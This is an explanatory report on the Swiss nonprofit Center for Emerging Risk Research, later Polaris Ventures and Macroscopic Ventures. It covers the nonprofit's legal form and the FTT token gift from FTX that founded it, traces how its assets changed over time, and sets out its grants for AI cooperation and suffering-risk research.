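# The founding endowment of the Center for Emerging Risk Research

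## What is the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and who set it up?

The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) was a research and grant-making nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland. It began in 2019, became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and now operates as Macroscopic Ventures. The people behind it came from a small network within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They were particularly concerned about the risk of vast suffering in the future.

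Press reports based on the nonprofit's financial statements trace its early wealth to a grant CERR received in 2019 of FTT, the digital token that the crypto exchange FTX issued that year. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, put CERR's equity (its assets minus its debts) at around $45 million in late 2020 and $550 million in September 2021, most of it hard to sell. It put total assets at about $200 million by July 2022. In 2026 the nonprofit had a team of 14 and planned to spend up to $100 million that year on grants and investments, according to Macroscopic's job advertisement *Operations Manager Finance and Compliance*. Some of that money may not have come from the tokens, since the nonprofit also invested early in the AI company Anthropic.

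### The register entry

Every body in the Swiss commercial register has a permanent number, and CERR's is CHE-455.562.321. It kept that number through both changes of name, so Polaris Ventures and Macroscopic Ventures are the same legal person as CERR, not successors to it.

Two private services reproduce the official data. OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a June 2026 printout, draws on Zefix, the federal index of the cantonal registers, and on the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes changes to the register. Moneyhouse, a company-data service, has an older version of the entry and the text of several gazette notices. Neither copy has legal force, but both agree with the nonprofit's own statement, Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021), on the number, the Basel-Stadt registration and the legal form, an association (*Verein*).

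The stated purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations as comprehensively as possible, chiefly by promoting research on avoiding technological risks and putting its results into practice. The entry then names the fields that matter most:

- artificial intelligence
- decision theory and game theory, the formal study of how agents should choose, alone or against one another
- research on how to rank the world's problems
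- moral philosophy and population ethics, which deals with the value of bringing more or fewer beings into existence
- peace and conflict research

CERR was to pursue all this through its own research and by raising and awarding grants, in Switzerland and abroad, without commercial aims.

The 2021 statement names a board of four: Ruairi Donnelly as president, David Althaus as vice president, Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. A gazette notice of June 2023 and the printout of June 2026 list the same four. Vollmer also sat on the executive management. According to the 2023 notice, Donnelly, Althaus and Vollmer had all previously lived in Berlin, and by then no board member lived in Switzerland. Two other people, Stefan Huber and Adrian Hutter, both in Zurich, could sign for the nonprofit. This may have been a legal necessity, because an association that must register needs a representative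 who lives in Switzerland.

The association changed its statutes on 1 July 2022 to rename itself Polaris Ventures, and the gazette published the change on 1 September. It changed its statutes again on 15 September 2022, but not in any way that the register has to publish. It was using its present name, Macroscopic Ventures, by 2025, the date of a page on its focus areas cited in the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. By June 2026, its purpose clause had gained a sentence allowing work on animal protection and the reduction of animal suffering.

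### An association, not a foundation

People often mistakenly call CERR a foundation. Its close partner, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group on future suffering, did so in passing in 2020. The distinction matters a lot to anyone trying to trace money.

Article 80 of the civil code, in droit-bilingue.ch's *210 Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907*, defines the creation of a Swiss foundation (*Stiftung*) as "the endowment of assets for a particular purpose". The founder does this by public deed or by will, and the foundation then goes into the commercial register on the basis of its charter. Its board must appoint external auditors unless the supervisory authority, a state body, grants an exemption. In Basel, one authority oversees the foundations of both Basel cantons.

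An association begins with a group of people. Under article 60, in Lawbrary's *Swiss Civil Code*, an association with a non-commercial purpose becomes a legal person as soon as its articles show that it is intended to be one. The articles must be in writing and cover its objects, resources and organisation. "Resources" here means where money will come from, such as dues or gifts. There is no minimum sum, so the members could begin with no money. Under article 52, in Legislationline's *Civil Code of the Swiss Confederation* (1907), an association of this kind does not need to register in order to exist.

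Unlike a foundation, an ordinary association has no state supervisor, and its board answers to the members' meeting. An association needs an audit only if it exceeds a certain size, and one that does not have to register can keep simpler books, as PwC's *The new Swiss financial reporting law* (2015) explains. Swiss law does not generally require either kind of body to publish its accounts, but a foundation must submit them to its supervisor.

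The register can show who runs CERR and for what purpose, but it has no field for an endowment. Moneyhouse lists the capital as "unknown", which doesn't suggest concealment, because an association has no nominal capital to enter. A gift of tokens worth tens of millions could have arrived in 2019 without appearing in the public entry.

The word "endowment" therefore fits CERR only loosely. The tokens went into the general assets of an association, not into a fund that a founder had restricted to a fixed purpose. The association's members can change its aims, as they did when they later added animal protection. A foundation's board could not have made that change alone, because changing a foundation's purpose requires a decision by a state authority.

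### When CERR began

Moneyhouse dates CERR's entry in the commercial register to 18 September 2019. The first gazette notice probably appeared on or shortly before 23 September 2019, judging by the register office's current timetable, under which entries are published within about three working days.

The association must be somewhat older than its entry in the commercial register, because the Basel office requires minutes of the meeting that adopted the statutes and elected the board before it will register an association (Handelsregisteramt Basel-Stadt, *Belege für die Neueintragung eines Vereins im Handelsregister*, 2023). The minutes must identify who chaired the meeting and who kept the record. If the same rule applied in 2019, the office's file on CERR names at least two people who were at the founding meeting. The published entry lists board members and signatories but doesn't identify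 the founders, and the 2021 statement doesn't specify who sat on the board in September 2019. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that the four board members were the founders.

A different date has caused some confusion. The register has an auditor for CERR, Balfina Revision AG of Basel, only from 8 October 2020, more than a year after the first entry. It would be natural to suppose that CERR had by then grown past the size at which the law demands an audit. The article on audits, which Omnilex reproduces in full, sets three limits:

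- total assets of CHF 10 million
- turnover of CHF 20 million
- an annual average of 50 full-time staff

An association that exceeds two of these in two successive business years must have a full external audit. An association that must be audited must also register under article 61 of the code, which Handelsregisteramt Basel-Stadt prints on its form for associations, *Handelsregisteranmeldung für Vereine*. An association must also register if it runs a commercial operation or mainly collects or distributes charitable assets abroad. The rule on assets abroad took effect only in 2023, so it cannot have applied to CERR at the start.

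CERR probably registered by choice in September 2019. The audit limits cannot have required it to, because they are measured over two business years and CERR was new. The limits are also a poor explanation for why it has an auditor. With equity of around $45 million in late 2020, CERR was well over the limit for assets, but an audit was only mandatory if it exceeded a second limit too. It cannot have exceeded the staff limit, since it employs only 14 people even now. Its turnover would therefore have had to be above CHF 20 million in both 2019 and 2020, and one big gift in 2019 would not have achieved that. Below the limits, the law leaves audits to the articles and the members' meeting, so CERR most likely appointed an auditor voluntarily once it had a large sum to account for.

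The nonprofit's own profile on Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, lists 2019 as the founding year, and no document supports 2018 or any other earlier year. The register alone does not rule out 2018, because an association can exist for months or years before anyone registers it. The EA Forum's wiki once listed 2020, which an editor later corrected to 2019. The error is understandable, since CLR was still describing CERR as "newly founded" in December 2020.

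### Suffering risks

The idea of s-risks connects the academic subjects listed in the purpose clause, which otherwise look unrelated. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale in the future. Unlike extinction, which would leave the future empty, it involves a future full of beings, a great many of whom are suffering. Some of them might be digital minds, if such minds can suffer.

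*Our plans for 2020*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), names malevolence, accident and conflict as the ways an s-risk could come about, and treats conflict as among the most important and neglected of them. If two powerful AI systems, or people armed with them, have opposed goals, one side may try to extract concessions by threatening what the other cares about. If the other side cares about preventing suffering, the threat is to cause it, and the harm occurs when bargaining fails and someone carries out the threat. Researchers therefore look to game theory for ways AI systems could make credible commitments and reach agreements without destructive conflict. One proposal on CLR's list is the surrogate goal, where an agent deliberately comes to care about something harmless as well, so that a threatener will target that and little is lost if the threat is carried out.

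Whether this deserves priority depends on premises that many people reject, and CLR was fairly open about those premises. It sought donations from people who gave real weight to suffering-focused ethics, thought s-risks were not unlikely compared with very good futures, or saw the work as especially neglected and reasonably tractable. Donors also needed some confidence in CLR's strategy, which might mean they thought transformative AI had at least a 5 to 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. CLR advised people who disagreed to give elsewhere.

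### The ties to EAF and CLR

CLR grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity with roots in Basel and Berlin. EAF had worked on s-risks partly through its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute. CLR moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in late 2019, within months of CERR's registration in Basel. In 2020, EAF combined its own s-risk work with the institute's under the CLR name. CLR remained part of EAF until late 2021.

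Several of the people on CERR's register entry had earlier ties to this network. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* reports that Vollmer left CLR in June 2020, that CLR then began trying out a new director, and that Kestenholz, a part-time operations analyst, left the same year. Althaus had co-written one of the essays CLR referred readers to for its basic strategy, as well as a 2020 article on malevolent actors that CLR counted among its own research. An Adrian Hutter of Google's Zurich office, very probably the same person as CERR's signatory, wrote a game theory paper after conversations at a CLR workshop in 2019. Donnelly has the weakest documented link, since CLR only thanked Donnelly in its plans for 2020 for comments on a draft.

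In its 2020 review, published that December, CLR wrote that some of its staff had also begun advising CERR "last year". Elsewhere in the review, "last year" clearly means 2019, so the advising must have started within a few months of CERR's registration. CLR promised to begin recommending grants to CERR as CLR became better able to assess them, and called this an opportunity "to leverage our work for further impact".

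Being heard by CERR was worth far more to CLR, a group of about ten full-time staff, than full control of its own grant fund. The CLR Fund held $576,879 at the end of November 2020, and CERR's equity at about that time was nearly 80 times as large.

CERR and CLR were legally separate. CERR had its own articles, board and register number, while CLR still belonged to EAF, and CLR stated that the CLR Fund would continue to operate independently of CERR. CLR could recommend grants, but CERR's board had to decide on them. The separation was less complete in practice. By 2021, former CLR staff held two of CERR's four board seats, and CERR had already committed money to CLR, whose staff were advising CERR. CLR disclosed both the advice and the commitment in the same review, but did not describe how CERR kept that advice separate from its decisions about CLR.

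## Where did the founding money come from, and whose was it?

According to a February 2023 Wall Street Journal story, CERR's first large asset was about 11.2 million FTT tokens, which FTX sent in 2019 at the request of Ruairi Donnelly. Donnelly, listed as president in CERR's register entry, was FTX's chief of staff at the time. It is less clear who made the gift, because FTX sent the tokens but Donnelly's lawyer maintains that they were wages FTX owed him. The question began to matter in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt and its new managers set about recovering money for creditors, including money that had gone to charities.

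### FTT and the staff price

Many crypto exchanges issue a token that gives holders benefits on the exchange. FTX's token was FTT, which lowered holders' trading fees and could be used as collateral. FTX also promised to spend part of its fee income buying and destroying FTT until at least half of all the tokens were gone. This gave people a reason to hold FTT and tied its price to the exchange's success.

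FTX created the token around May 2019, issued 350 million and set half of them aside for itself, according to an investigation for the Delaware bankruptcy court (Cleary 2024, *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*). FTX reported that by 21 July it had sold roughly 73 million to early buyers at 10 to 80 cents each, and it planned to open public trading at $1. Early buyers couldn't sell immediately because FTX locked all the tokens at first and released them gradually, on a schedule that depended partly on how and when the holder had acquired them.

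Early staff could buy at 5 cents, according to both the Journal and Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite*, a book about FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. That price looks generous in hindsight, but Lewis wrote that most employees turned the offer down, according to The Block's *CZ declined to pay $40 million to SBF*. Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, turned down a chance to buy at 10 cents.

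FTT opened at $1, but its early market price may have depended partly on buying by Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, which had a strong interest in keeping the price up. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that the firm received 60 to 70 percent of the initial distribution of FTT. Fortune (2023) reported that Bankman-Fried thought $1 was "a psychologically important price" and told Alameda to buy if FTT started to fall below it.

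### The transfer, step by step

The American Bankruptcy Institute's digest, *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, preserves the opening of the Journal's story. That opening attributes each claim with unusual care. CryptoPotato, a crypto news site, summarised more of the story.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| FTX offered early employees FTT at 5 cents, weeks before public trading opened at $1 | The Journal's own reporting; Lewis gives the same price |
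| Donnelly asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of salary for FTT, about 11.2 million tokens | Donnelly's lawyer |
| FTX sent the tokens to CERR as a grant, at Donnelly's request | CERR's financial statements |
| CERR made millions of dollars selling tokens in 2019 and 2020 | The financial statements and unnamed people |
| Most of the nonprofit's wealth came from this transfer | Unnamed people |

The lawyer's figures fit the staff price:

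- $562,000 ÷ $0.05 = 11,240,000 FTT
- 11,240,000 FTT × $1 = $11,240,000

Within weeks, the tokens were worth twenty times their cost on paper. They made up about 3.2 percent of all FTT in existence. Because of the lock-up, CERR could not have sold them all on the first day, and trying to sell that many at once would probably have pushed the price down.

The financial statements are the best evidence for the transfer itself, because they are CERR's own accounts and predate the controversy over FTX. Whose money it was depends on the salary exchange, but the only evidence for that exchange in the published reporting is the lawyer's word.

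FTX made the staff offer before public trading opened in July 2019, but CERR did not register until that September. CERR may already have existed as an unregistered association, or FTX may have sent the tokens some time after Donnelly asked for them. The Journal's opening paragraphs give the order of events but no date for the transfer.

Donnelly was one of Alameda's first employees and became chief of staff at FTX when the exchange launched in 2019. He still worked at FTX while CERR was selling tokens. According to CryptoPotato, he resigned from both companies later in 2020 to concentrate on the nonprofit. CryptoPotato's summary also mistakenly dates the start of public trading to 2020, possibly because the Journal gives "2019 and 2020" as the years of the sales.

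The lawyer told the Journal that a colleague of Donnelly's at FTX and Alameda had also given CERR FTT worth $30,000. That would be 600,000 tokens at the staff price or 30,000 at the opening price, a small addition to Donnelly's 11.2 million in either case.

### The $150 million and the $30 million

News sites have given incompatible accounts of two larger figures from the Journal's story. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reported that the token sales had netted the charity $150 million. CryptoPotato and Coinlive, another crypto news site, gave $150 million as the nonprofit's total assets in early 2023, with about $30 million of that stuck at FTX.

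The second reading is almost certainly right. To raise $150 million from 11.24 million tokens, CERR would have needed an average price of more than $13. FTT traded at about $1.20 shortly after its launch and had quadrupled by the end of 2020, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Token*. Even if CERR had sold every token then, at around $4.80, it would have raised about $54 million. CryptoSlate also contradicts itself, describing the $30 million later in the same article as part of "Polaris's $150 million assets".

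The sales in 2019 and 2020 brought in "millions", according to the Journal, and no more exact total is public. The $150 million was the value of what Polaris Ventures, as CERR was by then called, owned in 2023, not a sum anyone was demanding.

The $30 million was in an FTX account that froze when the exchange collapsed. All the summaries agree on that, and DigitalMoneyBox's *Former FTX Executive Accused of Fueling a Charity Through Discounted FTT Purchase* attributes the figure to Donnelly's lawyer, who described Polaris as a major creditor in the bankruptcy. The accusation in that headline came from the Journal's unnamed sources, not from a prosecutor or a court. Like FTX's other customers, Polaris had a claim on the bankrupt company but could not withdraw its money.

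Reports differ on what Polaris did about the locked account. CryptoSlate reported that Polaris had filed a motion to unlock it, and that the lawyer had made the case for Donnelly in a court filing of 14 February 2023. CryptoPotato and Coinlive reported only that Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account, and CryptoPotato put the price at cents on the dollar. Creditors commonly sell their claims when they would rather have some cash now than wait years for a payout.

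The reports of a motion and a filing are probably mistaken. The lawyer's own firm quotes the supposed court statement as something he told the Journal. CryptoPotato reports that the Journal's story came out on a Tuesday, and the 14th of February was a Tuesday, so CryptoSlate may have mistaken the article's date for a filing date.

### Was the donor FTX or Donnelly?

FTX could be considered the donor because it issued the tokens and sent them directly to CERR, which recorded them as a grant in its accounts. Nothing in the published account suggests that Donnelly ever held the tokens.

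Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, rejects that description. In Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, he said the tokens took the place of Donnelly's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". He added that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. According to CryptoPotato, Halperin also said Donnelly had intended to give part of his income to charity since starting at Alameda in 2017.

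Payroll giving works in much the same way. When an employee asks the employer to send part of their pay to a charity, the money leaves the employer's bank account, but most people would still call the employee the donor. If the salary exchange happened as Halperin describes it, the same is true of Donnelly. The word "grant" in the accounts is only weak evidence against this, because a bookkeeper who receives tokens from FTX might well enter FTX as the source. Pay records would be much better evidence, particularly any from 2019 showing that FTX owed Donnelly the $562,000 and that both sides treated the tokens as payment.

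The American Bankruptcy Institute's version of the Journal's headline has "Insider Token Prices", while Mintz's has "Employee Token Prices". Mintz's version fits the known facts better, since FTX made the offer to early staff generally.

### Why the answer matters for a clawback

US bankruptcy law allows an estate to undo some transfers a company made before it failed. The estate can do this if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent at the time and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A company receives nothing in return for a gift, so a donation from an insolvent company can be challenged even if the charity acted in good faith. Wages are different because paying a debt counts as receiving value.

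If FTX was the donor, it gave away 11.2 million tokens and received nothing in return. If Donnelly was the donor, FTX paid off a $562,000 debt and Donnelly gave away his own property.

Even under the second description, an estate could still dispute the price. An outside buyer would have paid between $1.1 million and $9 million for the same tokens before the listing, and their market value was $11.2 million when trading opened. But the tokens were locked, FTX had only just created them, and most staff had declined to pay even 5 cents. A court would have to value a new, untested token as of the day of the exchange, and the later price would be a poor guide.

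The timing of the transfer also favoured CERR. The federal rule on such transfers covers the two years before the bankruptcy filing, here back to November 2020, and FTX sent the tokens in 2019. An estate can also use state laws that cover longer periods, up to six years in some states, so the date alone did not rule out a claim. But on the "equivalent value" route, FTX's managers would have had to show that FTX was already insolvent in 2019, when it was only months old.

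A US bankruptcy court can refuse to pay a creditor who has received a recoverable transfer and not returned it. A dispute over the 2019 tokens could therefore have held up the $30 million in the frozen account, and any potential buyer of the rights to the account would have had to allow for that risk.

### What FTX's managers did

According to CryptoSlate, the managers announced in December 2022 that they would arrange for recipients to return donated money, and would sue those who refused and seek interest. They have made no known public statement about the Polaris tokens.

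Their lawyers worked from a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest. They contacted over 300 nonprofits that had together received more than $200 million. Cleary found that by May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 of these without going to court. The negotiations were partly about establishing that the money had come from FTX, which Halperin denies in Donnelly's case. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* reported that Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities at the centre of effective altruism, was among those that settled.

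The closest parallel to Donnelly's case reached a judge in January 2026. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's charitable giving, wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to the nonprofit 1Day Sooner. The trust that now recovers money for FTX's creditors objected. Judge Karen Owens ruled that the trust had no credible basis for objecting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026) reported that she also said the trust's efforts had harmed all parties, and that the trust was facing sanctions. The trust gave notice of an appeal two days after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

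The ruling slightly supports Halperin's view, since the judge let an employee direct FTX pay to a charity over the trust's objection. But it doesn't settle the matter, because Rheingans-Yoo was a creditor deciding where a payment from the bankruptcy should go, whereas CERR received its tokens, and sold at least some of them, years before FTX failed.

No news coverage has surfaced of a lawsuit, settlement or ruling over the 2019 tokens that names Donnelly or the nonprofit. This is fairly good evidence that there was no major court fight, but it isn't proof, because the FTX docket had more than 15,000 entries by May 2024 and a private settlement might have gone unnoticed. A new suit is unlikely because an estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, and that period ended in November 2024. The main exception is a recipient who has agreed to extend the deadline, as people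 sometimes do while they negotiate. The trust is still pursuing suits filed before the deadline, including one against another nonprofit, The Goodly Institute. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) addressed the institute's request to dismiss that suit.

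## How large was the endowment, and how did its value change?

According to Donnelly's lawyer, the 11.2 million FTT in CERR's founding endowment cost $562,000 in salary and were worth about $11.2 million when public trading opened. Two years later, CERR reportedly had equity of $550 million.

The $11.2 million figure is the most sensible estimate of CERR's starting endowment, although it was only a paper value while the tokens were locked. It may also be too low, because CERR did not register until September 2019 and the price rose in the following months. According to Portal Cripto, a Brazilian crypto site, FTT closed 2019 at $2.14, which would make 11.24 million tokens worth about $24 million.

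The $550 million includes two years of price rises and whatever else CERR had bought or received in the meantime, so it is not the size of a gift.

### The published figures

| Date | Amount | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | Equity | EA Forum wiki, citing CLR's 2020 review |
| Late May 2021 | $350 million | Equity, "mostly illiquid assets" | EA Forum wiki |
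| September 2021 | $550 million | Equity, "mostly illiquid assets" | EA Forum wiki |
| July 2022 | $200 million | Total assets | EA Forum wiki |
| Early 2023 | $150 million | Total assets | The Journal, as retold by CryptoPotato |

Illiquid assets are ones the owner can't sell quickly without accepting a lower price. Shares in a private company are illiquid, and so is a very large holding of a thinly traded token.

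The 2022 figure is for total assets rather than equity, so it doesn't subtract debts. A grant-maker that has promised money over several years may count the unpaid part as a debt, and CERR made some large promises in 2021. Its equity in July 2022 may therefore have been somewhat below $200 million, and the fall from $550 million somewhat steeper than it looks.

### Where the wiki got its numbers

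Four of the five figures come from one volunteer-edited page, and one editor, who signs as Pablo, seems to have entered all four. The EA Forum log gives the date of each edit and the number of characters added and removed, so readers can work out what changed when. Pablo added the $45 million on 24 May 2021 and replaced it with the $350 million a day later. On 7 September, Pablo changed only the date, from "late May" to "September", and the amount, from $350 million to $550 million. Pablo added the $200 million on 22 July 2022, when updating the page for the nonprofit's new name.

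The $45 million figure has the weakest support. Pablo credited it to CLR's review of 2020, by Stefan Torges, but it isn't in the copy on CLR's site, CLR's original Forum post, or the comments on that post. The post gives CLR's reserves and the balance of the CLR Fund, but on CERR's finances it mentions only a commitment to pay roughly a "fair share" of CLR's costs. Perhaps CLR edited the post after Pablo read it, or Pablo learned the figure some other way and cited the wrong source. The figure's quick deletion isn't much evidence against it, since Pablo had found a more recent one.

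The $350 million figure is probably better supported. In the edit that introduced it, Pablo also added two references, a page on the company-data site business-monitor.ch and CERR's own *Transparency* page. The company-data site is an unlikely source because the Swiss register has no field for an association's equity. The transparency page is more plausible. Its Center for Emerging Risk Research abstract covers only the registration, legal form and board, but the full page may have had a line on finances. Such a line would explain the accountant's phrasing and the September edit, which looks like someone copying over an updated version. If so, the figures for 2021 came from CERR itself.

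CERR's accounts for 2019 and 2020 would at least settle the $45 million, but no public copy is known.

A grant commitment provides one rough check on the jump in early 2021. In early May 2021, CERR committed $15 million to a new foundation for cooperative AI. That is a third of CERR's equity at the end of 2020, which is a lot for one project, but about 4 percent of $350 million.

### Do the figures track the price of FTT?

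If CERR had kept all its tokens and owned nothing else, its equity divided by 11.2 million would equal the price of FTT. CERR had sold some tokens by the end of 2020, so the two figures are unlikely to match exactly, but comparing them gives a rough idea of how much of its wealth depended on FTT.

Portal Cripto would be a poor source on its own, but where its data overlap with those of CoinDesk and CoinGecko, a crypto data service, the prices are close. For example, all three give prices within a dollar of each other for the peak on 9 September 2021.

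| Date | Figure ÷ 11.2 million | Market price of FTT |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $4 | About $4.80 to $5.77 at the end of the year |
| Late May 2021 | $31 | $61 on 11 May, $23 on 26 June |
| Early September 2021 | $49 | $23 on 26 June, $85 on 9 September |
| July 2022 | $18 | $38 at the start of the year, $22 on 8 November |

CERR's equity grew about twelvefold between late 2020 and September 2021, while the price of FTT rose nearly fifteenfold from the end of 2020 to its peak. Very few assets rose that much. This fits the claim by the Journal's unnamed sources that most of the nonprofit's wealth came from Donnelly's transfer, and it suggests that CERR still held a large part of its money in FTT in 2021.

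A holding in FTT would also help to explain the word "illiquid". According to CoinGecko, FTT trading averaged $100 million a day or less before the November 2022 crisis. At that rate, a holding worth several hundred million dollars would have equalled several days of total trading, so CERR could not have sold it quickly without pushing the price down.

But the test is easy to pass, because FTT fell so far between 11 May and 26 June 2021 that any equity figure from about $256 million to $689 million would have matched the price on some day in between. The September figure is also easy to match, since it may have been a few weeks old when Pablo entered it and FTT rose from $23 to $85 during the summer.

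A match would not prove that CERR held 11.2 million tokens, either. It could have held fewer tokens plus other cryptocurrencies, shares or cash from earlier sales. Its accountants might have valued locked or hard-to-sell tokens below the market price. A new donor could have given CERR money in 2021, though no one has reported a gift that large.

The market price sets a rough upper limit on the number of tokens. At $5.77 each, $45 million would have covered 7.8 million FTT, and at the September peak of $85, $550 million would have covered about 6.5 million. Unless the accounts valued the tokens at a discount, or the figures dated from days when the price was lower, CERR had by then parted with a good share of the original 11.2 million, as the sales in 2019 and 2020 would suggest.

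Falling prices must have caused most of the drop to $200 million by July 2022. The known commitments from 2021 are far too small to account for a loss of $350 million, and FTT lost more than half its value between its September 2021 peak and the end of that year.

### The Anthropic investments

CERR also put money into Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to the EA Forum wiki's page on the company, CERR took part in both of its first two funding rounds:

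- **Series A (2021):** Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, with money from Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and others.
- **Series B (2022):** Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried. Caroline Ellison of Alameda and Nishad Singh, another FTX executive, also invested.

According to CryptoPotato's summary of the Journal's story, the nonprofit used its new capital to invest in AI companies, including Anthropic. Money from FTT therefore probably paid for at least some of the shares, although no public document traces the proceeds of a token sale to the Anthropic investment.

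The shares cannot explain the rise of about $305 million in CERR's equity in early 2021. The whole Series A was worth $124 million, and CERR was one of several investors. Buying shares also doesn't increase the buyer's equity at the time of purchase, because it exchanges cash or tokens for shares of the same value.

They may explain a lot of what happened later. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *What's rarer than a unicorn?*) and listed on the stock market on 19 November. Scripps News put its value at $1.5 trillion in the headline *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the closing price of $97 a share. The $200 billion difference doesn't matter here, because both values are vastly higher than any valuation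 at which investors were buying in 2021.

This can't be reliably converted into a dollar figure for the nonprofit, because neither the amount it invested nor the size of its stake is public. Later funding rounds also created new shares, which reduced each early investor's percentage stake. The nonprofit may also have sold some or all of its shares. The EA Forum wiki lists the two rounds under "past investments", which could mean that the nonprofit has sold the shares or just that it bought them some time ago.

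### What FTX's collapse cost

According to CoinGecko, FTT traded at $22.08 on 8 November 2022, the day FTX halted withdrawals. Five days later it traded at $2.10. If the nonprofit, by then called Polaris Ventures, had still owned all 11.24 million tokens, their value would have fallen from about $248 million to about $24 million.

Polaris seems to have avoided a loss that severe. It had around $200 million in July 2022 and about $150 million in early 2023. Dividing the later figure by 11.2 million tokens gives about $13 a token, several times the price of FTT after the crash, so most of the money must have been in something else by then.

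If the $50 million drop came entirely from FTT, and FTT lost 90 percent of its value, Polaris would have held about $55 million of it in July 2022, or a little over a quarter of its assets. The real share could have been smaller if other investments also fell or if Polaris spent some of the money on grants. It could have been larger if new gifts or gains elsewhere, perhaps on Anthropic, hid part of the loss. Still, Polaris probably no longer held most of its wealth in FTT when the token collapsed.

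The $150 million also included roughly $30 million in the frozen FTX account, so the money Polaris could use was closer to $120 million, or less if much of that was in private shares.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which CERR had helped to fund, ran short of money at about the same time. In its appeal for 2023, CLR attributed a short-term shortfall to "recent events". It cut its planned budget for the year by 30 percent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. The timing suggests a link to FTX's collapse, and lower support from Polaris is a plausible cause. But many donors in effective altruism had money in crypto, and CLR could have lost support from several of them.

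### From $150 million to $100 million a year

By 2026 the nonprofit, now called Macroscopic Ventures, said it could spend much more than before. On its Idealist profile, it gives its capacity as "up to $100M annually in grants and investments" and says it expects to deploy significantly more in the years ahead. According to the EA Forum wiki, its grants in 2025 were around $30 million.

The $100 million is a ceiling that covers both investments and grants. Macroscopic may get back the money it invests, with a profit, unlike the money it grants. An organisation can therefore keep investing large sums for years without running down its assets at the same rate.

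Even so, the plan would be odd for an organisation with only $150 million. Spending $100 million a year would use that up in 18 months, assuming no returns, and Macroscopic expects to increase the rate. To give away $100 million a year for a decade, it would need about $1 billion before any investment returns. That figure is only illustrative, because Macroscopic has not published how much of the $100 million is for grants or how long it intends the money to last. But very probably, either its assets have grown well beyond the 2023 figure or it expects large new sums.

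The obvious explanation is that its Anthropic shares rose in value, provided it kept a reasonable number of them. New donors or other successful investments could also have contributed. If the shares account for most of the growth, much of today's money may still come from the FTT gift, but only because the nonprofit sold the tokens in time and bought the shares.

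## What did the money fund on AI and suffering risks?

CERR's largest known commitments were for research on how AI systems could cooperate with each other and with people. In 2021 it promised $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a grant-making charity, and $3 million for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. It also supported the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the s-risk research group whose staff advised CERR. CERR later funded work on AI law and the welfare of AI systems.

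### Early support for CLR

No grant from 2019 is documented, though CERR's accounts might list one. CERR may well have made none, since it registered only that September.

The earliest documented support dates from December 2020, when CLR wrote that CERR had committed to contribute roughly its "fair share". In effective altruism, this usually means that a donor pays a proportionate part of a group's costs and leaves room for others to give. CLR didn't state the amount, but it can be estimated from other figures CLR gave. Its 2021 budget was $1.83 million, or $152,500 a month, and it expected its reserves to last 6.5 months without CERR's money and 7.3 months with it.

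- If CERR promised a lump sum, it covered 0.8 months of costs, or about $122,000.
- If CERR promised to pay part of the bills as they came in, its share was 1 − 6.5 ÷ 7.3, or about 11 percent. That would be about $200,000 over the year.

Both results are rough. CLR's $950,000 in reserves would last 6.2 months at the budgeted rate, not 6.5, so CLR must have rounded its figures or assumed slightly lower spending. Either sum would have been less than 0.5% of CERR's reported equity at the time.

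The support soon grew, and by the time CLR reviewed 2021, CERR had made it grants of around $1,240,000, equal to about two thirds of CLR's budget for that year. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR credited its good financial position mainly to CERR and warned of "serious difficulties" if the support stopped. CLR's transparency page still listed CERR as an institutional donor in October 2026, alongside Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

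### The Cooperative AI Foundation

CERR made its $15 million commitment in early May 2021, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an older version of the EA Forum's wiki page on the nonprofit. The Cooperative AI Foundation confirms the amount on its website and credits it to Macroscopic Ventures, as CERR is now called.

CAIF had five founding trustees:

- Allan Dafoe, its first chair, now a researcher at Google DeepMind
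- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies government and policy
- Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer
- Ruairi Donnelly, CERR's president

Three CLR employees set up CAIF. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been a summer fellow at CLR, joined them and later became CAIF's research director.

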